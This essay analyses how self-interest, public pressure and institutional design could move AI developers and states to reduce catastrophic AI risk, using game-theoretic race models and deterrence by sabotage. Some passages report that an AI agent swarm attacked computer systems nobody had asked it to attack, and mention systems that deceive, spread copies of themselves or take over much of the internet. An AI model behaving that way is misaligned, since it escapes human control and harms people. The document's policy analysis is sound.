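# How to move powerful actors to reduce catastrophic AI risk: self-interest, public pressure and institutional design

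## Who would have to act to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and how can they be moved?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, or makes humans permanently lose control over their future. Someone might use an AI system to make a biological weapon or to bring down the networks that hospitals and banks run on. Or a system might pursue goals that nobody intended, and people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. How likely this is depends a good deal on frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models, and also on the few governments that could tell them what to do. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Much of the argument is about superintelligence, which does not exist yet and would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive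 work.

Experts disagree about the size of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings, a process known as the Delphi method. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. For "dangerous capabilities" (systems able to deceive, hack, design weapons or spread copies of themselves), the average estimate was 21.5%, or about 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

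That study set a fairly low bar for a catastrophe, however. It counted a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause those losses without killing anyone. Forecasters in tournaments with a much higher bar (800 million deaths in one of them) put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The different definitions explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, which will leave society time to adapt and which ordinary policy can handle. The other expects superintelligence. A politician who takes the "normal technology" view has little reason to accept the downsides of delay, so some attempts to move decision-makers are attempts to change their estimate of the danger.

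### Who decides

A powerful actor is a person or body whose decision alone can change how companies build frontier AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives politicians and the heads of AI companies as examples, but there are others.

| Actor | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Company heads and boards | When a model enters training, in-house use and public release |
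| Investors | The money for the next, more expensive model |
| Staff | The skilled work, and inside knowledge of what goes wrong |
| US president | Signature or veto on federal laws; executive orders; enforcement |
| US Congress | Federal law, hearings and subpoenas |
| US state governments | Binding rules where federal law leaves room; permission for data centres |
| European Union | The AI Act, which sets duties for companies that sell in its market |
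| China's leadership | What Chinese developers may build; whether China joins any agreement |
| Chip suppliers | Who gets the processors for training, within US export controls |
| Courts | Damages, orders to stop, and the survival of contested rules |
| Insurers | The price of cover for AI harms, or its refusal |

Not everyone in the table is strictly a powerful actor. One engineer who resigns changes little, and staff have influence mostly when they act together, as when 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Insurers and courts could have power over AI developers but do not yet have much. Saeri and colleagues list mandatory insurance and liability among the tools that would make developers bear costs they now pass on to others, and describe such tools for AI as new or absent. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол*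 ("Fear of losing control"), links to news of a lawsuit that seeks to stop AI development at five companies. Investors have just gained influence. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (*Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*) note that Donald Trump keeps the veto and the federal enforcement agencies until January 2029, and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They doubt that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law without a major incident. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects such a law, with mandatory testing, within months. The lawyers' caution seems better supported, because even with the 56 Senate seats that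 Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and eleven to override a veto. His forecast therefore depends largely on Trump agreeing to sign.

### What they are asked to do

The mildest requests concern testing and disclosure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed his requests to Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants frontier developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it in-house, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Each company would also admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access, modeled on the supervisors who work inside banks.

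Slowing down would require more. Amodei proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggest shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, with each company proving its safeguards before the next increase in capability. The staff letter is more modest. It asks the US government to support work on the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but does not call for a slowdown.

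The most restrictive option is a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of development, for a time or until conditions are met. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Amodei rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

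Much of this list comes from the companies. On 30 November 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all spoke in favor of limits or a global pact within hours of one another, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month.

### Why wanting restraint is not enough

The company heads may not mean what they say, but even if they mean every word, they could still go on. According to the staff letter, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if everyone held back, but each is tempted not to. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for two developers, with higher numbers being better.

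| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, and B reasons the same way. They both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The difference between 4 and 1 is the winner's advantage, or how much better it is to finish first in a technology race than second. The larger it is, the more a developer stands to lose by trusting its rival.

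Anthropic's own conduct fits the table. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, as an experiment, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The wait may be shorter because a company that waits alone bears the whole cost, though other explanations are possible.

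The table leaves out everyone except the two developers. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down bears the losses directly, while most of the safety benefit goes to society at large. Two companies could therefore agree to escape the trap, reach 3 each, and still take more risk than the public would choose, because their agreement would address only the harms that fall on them.

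### Three routes to one decision

Suppose company A is ready to train its next model, but its safety team asks the head of the company for three more months. (Anthropic made a similar choice in November, when it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.) There are three ways to get the head to agree to the delay.

An appeal to self-interest tries to change an actor's conduct by showing that restraint benefits it. The safety team might argue that a model that escapes control would ruin the company along with everyone else, or that careful companies hire better people. Amodei claims to have seen hiring work this way. When recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies "become much more interested" in it, which he calls a race to the top. Because he is describing his own company, his account shows that the mechanism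 is plausible but is little evidence of how strong it is.

The head of A may come to believe that a hurried win is worth only 2 in the table, because the winning model might be uncontrollable. A then does better by holding back if B holds back, by 3 to 2, but still does better by racing if B races, by 2 to 1. Persuasion can therefore make restraint attractive to A only if B also holds back, and A needs some way of knowing whether B does.

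Public pressure uses protests, campaigns, petitions and votes to make ignoring a demand worse for the actor who ignores it. Protesters outside the office, customers who leave and staff who threaten to quit might together take 2 points from whatever A gains by racing. A would then do better by holding back, whatever B did. But if nobody campaigns against B, it still gets 4 by racing while A waits. Pressure that gets a single company to hold back can therefore give the lead to a less careful one.

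Institutional design means choosing the rules, powers, penalties and checks under which actors decide. A law might fine any developer that trains such a model before outside testers have passed it. If the fine would take 2 points from either A or B, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. This can work even if the head of A doesn't fear for the future of humanity or care about protesters. The law may fail if inspectors can't catch violations or if B is in a country where it doesn't apply.

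In practice people mix these routes. Campaigners distinguish the inside game, which is private persuasion through briefings, memos and relationships with decision-makers, from the outside game of public pressure. These terms describe methods of influence, and either method may lead to a new law. An official might draft one after an adviser convinces them in private meetings, or a legislator might draft one for fear of losing a seat.

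### Five tests

We can compare the routes by asking whether each one reaches the actors who matter, works fast enough and lasts, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether the route could backfire.

It is hard for the public to put pressure on those in charge of AI, because the people in danger and the people in charge are mostly different people. The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for addressing them. Public pressure can fail because of low salience, which means that people give an issue little weight when they decide how to vote or act, even if they have an opinion on it. In an October 2026 survey, 66% of registered US voters wanted more regulation of AI, yet Hashim concluded that AI had not decided how people voted in November,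 except in a few local contests. National borders also limit public pressure, since neither American voters nor American laws bind a developer in China.

Speed matters because AI may become much more dangerous before a slow campaign can succeed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It hurt no one. Such events, alarming but not catastrophic, are called warning shots. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote this in September, and eleven weeks later there were still no new laws. The British campaign against the slave trade, which some activists take as a model, took two decades from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

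Some gains do not last. Safety advocates working inside governments helped bring about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the testing requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act, as Transformer reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Voluntary steps by companies are no more secure, and Amodei describes Anthropic's as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

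Parties to an agreement can verify each other's compliance through means such as embedded evaluators and outside auditors. Six companies that had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, including the chip supplier Nvidia, agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor may well discover a breach, but because the accord is voluntary, the company might face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

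Finally, a route can backfire. A movement's extreme wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but the research group Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Violence would more likely discredit the whole movement. New rules may backfire by shielding large companies from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. To address this, Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier developers. This would spare small companies, but one that was catching up with the leaders would face the costs just as it became a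 serious rival.

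## When is it in a state's own interest to stop racing?

A law can make two American companies hold back together, but no law binds both the United States and China. Each government will slow down only if its leaders come to think that doing so is good for their own country. Many people doubt that they ever will. They think the two states are in the same position as developers A and B, each better off racing whatever the other does, except that the losing state risks its independence rather than its market share.

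### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before arguing against it. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case for racing rests on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

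People can hold these beliefs without thinking that AI is safe. Researchers may need more capable models to study and to help them learn how to control such models, so a slowdown could delay safety research too. AI that speeds up AI research might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. The hardest argument to answer is that if China would run the risk anyway, an American halt would leave the danger in place and only change who wins.

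### Why a race gets more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity.

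A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has added risk without any benefit. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win without the cut, so each has less to lose by cutting. Enmity also encourages cutting, because it makes losing worse. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and every team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1).

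| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, knowing how rivals are doing can also raise the risk. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to.

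A single number, e, measures how bad a team thinks losing would be compared with a disaster. A team that would much rather lose than see a disaster has a low e, and a team that thinks the two are equally bad has an e of 1.

### A model in which stopping can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses separate numbers for the two and sets no limit on how bad a state can judge disaster to be. It responds to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that halting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

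Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide once whether to pause or to race. Five quantities settle what they get.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far the frontrunner leads | 0 (evenly matched) |
| W | Winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| C | Cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | varies |
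| σ | Technological uncertainty: the higher it is, the less a lead settles who wins | 0.1 |
| s | Safety level: the chance that the winner keeps control | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

The 15% risk from racing is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are evenly matched. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. In the example B is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, and this multiplies the racer's odds of winning by exp(1.5), about 4.5. The racer therefore wins 82% of the time and the pauser 18%. Each state's expected utility, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

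EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where s is the state's own safety level and t is its rival's. A state that wins gets 1 if it keeps control and suffers C if it does not. A state that loses gets 1 − W if the winner keeps control, and it too suffers C if the winner does not. Putting the example's numbers into the formula gives these payoffs to either state:

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
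|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, as advocates of racing say. When C is 3, it does better to pause if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.33) and to race if its rival races (−0.03 against −0.19). When C is 10, it does better to pause whatever its rival does, though only slightly better if its rival races.

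The switches come at two thresholds. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Pausing is its best reply to a rival that pauses once

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

and its best reply to a rival that races once

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

For the evenly matched states in the example, L is 0.5, and these formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, B falls to 0.75 and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety gives a state less of an advantage when luck plays a larger part.

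Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Preemption, below the lower threshold, both states race. In Trust, between the thresholds, both would rather pause together, but either will race if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, above the upper threshold, both pause without needing any assurance. The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. If Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races, and the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. (These figures are also calculated from the formulas.) So persuading the leader to pause may not end the race, because the state that is behind has less to lose by racing and must fear catastrophe more before it will stop.

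A threshold of 1.6 is not very demanding. With W at 1, total defeat is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, so to meet the threshold, losing control has to be worse than defeat by 1.6 times the distance between defeat and victory. Anyone who takes "losing control" to mean extinction would probably rate it as worse than that. Officials are more likely to disagree about the probability of losing control. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

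### Pausing that is not a halt

The paper is about a moratorium, but a state that "pauses" in its formulas can still win. When both states pause, one of them gets superintelligence with no risk, and each has an even chance of being the one. This describes very careful development better than a halt.

The upper threshold disappears if we change the model so that a state that pauses really has stopped and cannot win. If its rival races, the rival wins for certain, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. Joining the race would leave that chance at 15% and give the state an even chance of winning, so racing is better however terrible the catastrophe would be. Mutual restraint can still be stable, but that now depends on how much the states value a world without superintelligence. If they value it halfway between defeat and victory, C must exceed 2.3, rather than 1.6, for restraint to be stable.

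*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory on this cancellation. Two players watch the value of AGI change over time and choose when to deploy it, knowing that the first to do so takes nearly everything. A disaster would ruin both players whoever caused it, so its size does not affect when they deploy. Tan describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because deployment becomes harmful under more conditions while the incentive to deploy first stays the same. Tan also predicts that warning shots will not slow the race, because they do not reduce the winner's prize.

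Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to Tan's summary, they found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with its makers') exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, when each side can still influence the other, whereas Tan's players assume that their rival is accelerating. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only under that assumption. If one state's restraint makes the other any more likely to hold back, it lowers the total risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

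### Watching the rival and responding

Real states can watch each other and change course rather than deciding once and for all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace. Danger arises when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

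The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which racing causes a disaster. If the hazard is low, the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is high, permanent racing by both is unstable, because either would gain by slowing down for a while. In between, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing (advancing no faster than safety research), depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and this middle range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of that speed, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making AI safer. But when AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement between states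 that would hold if made early may therefore not hold if made later.

In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh made stopping permanent and varied how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn at once, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If they learn slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. If each strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both always race until disaster. This qualifies the warning from Armstrong and colleagues about information. Knowing how strong a rival is may lead a state to race harder, but knowing what the rival is doing lets it hold back when the rival does, which is why verification matters so much to any agreement. At moderate levels of trust, however, quicker detection can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.

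### Do leaders believe the cost is high?

Roussel and colleagues treat C as a fact that both states know. They accept that the perceived cost is what matters, and argue that it is rising. They cite as evidence open letters from 2023, polls of Americans, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, Biden's executive order on AI, and the government safety institutes that followed.

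Most of these steps required little sacrifice. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration, and heads of AI companies signed one of the letters and kept building AI. The executive order was a bigger commitment, but Trump has since rescinded it. The list also contains little evidence of what China's leaders believe, though in the model both states must see the danger. If only one does, the result may be Preemption or Subversion.

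Some of the model's other simplifications probably also make restraint look more attractive than it is. The authors expect that a third or fourth state in the race would leave less room for a moratorium. They also note that a government is not a single actor, and that a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the nation's long-run interest. The authors describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures the role of luck in the race. If superintelligence may be impossible, the whole race is worth less, which the formulas leave out.

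### A dilemma of trust

Roussel and colleagues use the name Trust for a game long known as the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects to be deserted will go for the hare. Good enough assurances that the other will stay therefore solve the problem. Assurances are useless in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the one that developers A and B faced, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

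Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a dilemma of this second kind. As Roussel and colleagues summarize the argument, a race raises the risks of great-power war and losing control so much that mutual restraint is the only rational strategy for a state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing a payoff table one step at a time. Dung is also an author of the Roussel paper, so the two papers are not independent. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

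They first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing creates more ways to fail. States could lose control of AI, or one might start a war to avoid falling permanently behind. AI might also find hidden nuclear submarines or disable an enemy's command systems, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that has discouraged nuclear attack. Racing would undermine safety research too, since testing a model for danger is of little use if a state won't risk stopping when the test finds it.

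Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring domination, which may take a large lead. Large leads are hard to keep. AI companies can't reliably stop a determined state from stealing their models, rivals can train their own systems on the outputs of a leader's models, and a desperate rival might bomb the leader's data centres. Military power also depends on building a lot of hardware, which better software may not speed up by much.

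At this stage, racing is still the safer choice. Its payoff is the same as that of holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and higher if the rival races (1 against 0). The table becomes a stag hunt only in the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the ground that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. But advocates of racing dispute whether rivals can cooperate, so the table illustrates the case for restraint more than it proves it.

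Their reply to the claim that China will race anyway is stronger. They argue that no one can be certain of this, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. The belief can make itself true, because a state that acts on it by racing persuades its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025 they did not think that states had begun racing for AGI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. They also cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in Chinese rhetoric or spending that China was racing for AGI. This evidence predates the events of 2026, and advocates of racing could reply that a government would hide an AGI project.

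### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that doesn't trust its rival could threaten to wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this system, no state would try to build superintelligence because it would expect others to stop it, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres.

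The threat of sabotage lowers the expected reward for racing, so it can work even if no one fears AI itself. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, sabotage that halved the boost from racing would lower the threshold for mutual restraint from about 1.6 to 0.8.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence through mutual sabotage deserves study but doubt it would stay stable. Sabotage can't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, and in time a state may not need large, visible data centres at all. If states learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believes superintelligence is being trained there, and start a nuclear war. Deterrence also works only on leaders who know about the threat and believe it, and there may always be some who don't know about it.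 Other critics go further, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose response is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Deterrence might gain time, but it carries some risk of war. Racing does too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which risk is greater.

### What an advocate could change

Advocates can try to change what leaders believe about how much harm losing control of AI would do, how large an advantage the winner would gain and what the rival intends.

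Trying to encourage restraint by raising the perceived cost can backfire, because the same briefing that convinces an official that superintelligence could destroy humanity may also convince them that it would let its owner rule the world. If an official puts W at 0.7 and C at 1, with σ at 0.1 and the states evenly matched, mutual restraint is stable because the threshold is 0.8. If a briefing then raises the official's W to 1 and C to 1.5, the threshold rises to 1.6 and restraint is no longer stable, even though the official is more afraid. Warnings are therefore safer when they stress that nobody, including the winner, would control the system.

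Lowering the perceived winner's advantage means arguing either that a lead won't last or that the loser will still do well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the second argument. If AI brings enormous wealth, a state could gain more from a smaller share after a careful, cooperative transition than it can expect from fighting for all of it. Extra wealth also matters less the richer people are. Suppose the winner of a race becomes 100 times richer and the loser stays as it is, while sharing would make each 50 times richer. US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis put relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast extra money loses its value, at 1.4. At that rate, becoming 50 times richer is worth 94% as much as becoming 100 times richer, so a state should not race unless it has at least a 94% chance of winning safely (this calculation is not from the paper).

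This argument is much weaker for leaders who want power over their rivals, because two states can't both be the stronger one. It also requires the loser to believe that the winner will share. Tan recommends making binding promises in advance to share the prize, because they would shrink the reward for finishing first.

Trust in the rival matters most when C lies between the two thresholds. In the worked example, a state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79% likely to pause too. At a C of 3 the figure is 48%, and at 5 it is 20%. States that fear the technology more therefore need less trust in each other to pause. But each state also has to convince the other that it might pause. The American national plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, which probably makes it harder for Beijing to believe that the United States would.

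## Why do company leaders who fear catastrophe keep building?

In most models of races between states, a government that fears catastrophe enough will hold back, at least if its rival does. The behavior of company leaders is harder to explain. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), but the company keeps training more capable models. Warning him that AI could kill him and everyone he knows would tell him little that he doesn't already believe.

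### One leader's choice

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why people might knowingly take such a risk. As in the race between companies, most of the harm would fall on others, and somebody else may take the same risk anyway. In one example, someone deciding whether to release the largest model so far sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as their own career, which would suffer badly if they called off the project.

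Suppose a company head would lose half the value of her career by cancelling a project, and that she values humanity's future at ten times her career. If going ahead carries a 1% risk of losing that future, her expected loss is 0.1 careers, compared with 0.5 from cancelling, so she goes ahead. She would cancel only if she valued humanity's future at more than 50 times her career. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how that threshold depends on what she thinks a rival will do.

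| What she believes | Risk if she builds | Risk if she cancels | Value of humanity's future at which she cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build it | 1% | 0% | 50 careers |
| If she cancels, there is an 80% chance that a rival builds an equally risky model | 1% | 0.8% | 250 careers |
| If she cancels, there is an 80% chance that a rival builds a model twice as risky | 1% | 1.6% | Never |
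| There is an 80% chance that a rival builds a model twice as risky, whatever she does | 2.6% | 1.6% | 51 careers |

In the third row, an appeal to survival gives the leader more reason to build, because she thinks she is the safer builder and that her model would replace a rival's. In the fourth row, the rival builds anyway, so her model only adds to the danger. Her decision therefore depends on whether a careful company replaces a careless one or merely joins it, and she can't learn which from warnings about extinction.

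Amodei's reasons for founding Anthropic resemble the third row. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so the total risk could be lower with a careful company than without one. He expects most of this reduction to come from a race to the top, in which other companies imitate Anthropic. He also admits that a leading company sets a stronger example but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that this is a bad trade if even the most responsible company falls far short of what safety requires.

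Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all still train frontier models, so Anthropic has not obviously replaced another developer. Its case for building then depends on other companies copying its safety practices. At most one of these five companies can be the safest, but people who profit from building AI have a motive to believe that theirs is.

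### What the same risk costs everyone else

Most people face the danger without holding a stake in the company. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, estimates what they would gain if the danger were removed. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than the country's annual economic output per person, about $85,000. For some 340 million Americans, it adds up to $34 trillion, 17 times what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading.

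Jones then asked how much a country should spend to lower the risk. His model assumes the following:

- A single typical person pays for all the precautions and gets all the benefit.
- A catastrophe may strike once, after ten years, with a probability of 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

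Under these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averaged over 8% of GDP, and most combinations justified at least 1%. The exceptions mainly combined a low risk with precautions that did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high. On the assumptions above, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost $85,000 a person. The paper is an early draft, and its formulas appear to weigh ten years of risk reduction against one year of spending. The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model, but it measures only what a citizen would gain if the risk disappeared, not what it would cost to remove it.

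Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI. In earlier work he found that if AI reduces deaths from other causes, people might rationally accept fairly large risks to get it. Ordinary citizens may therefore have more to gain from a safer route to AI than from no AI.

A company founder stands to gain far more than a citizen. Amodei and his six co-founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, an average of about $21 billion each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But greed alone doesn't explain their behavior well. Jones concluded in another paper that as people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable to them and slowing down a dangerous technology makes more sense. A billionaire who accepts a 1% risk of death to become somewhat richer is making a bad bet even for himself. Ambition, the hope of medical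 cures and the belief that someone worse would build the technology otherwise probably matter more.

### Appeals to what leaders want

No published experiment seems to have compared different appeals on company heads. The evidence is mostly what leaders have said and done.

An appeal to personal survival can fail because the listener hopes AI will save their life. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In a discussion of YonatanK's *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025), one commenter compared the risk from AI to the risk from ageing, which will kill him anyway. For someone who thinks like this, delay is also dangerous, but even a selfish person might accept some. An American man of 60 has roughly a 1% chance of dying within a year. If he thinks AI will end ageing,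 a year's delay is worthwhile for him when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Someone who starts from Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% risk could easily believe that it would.

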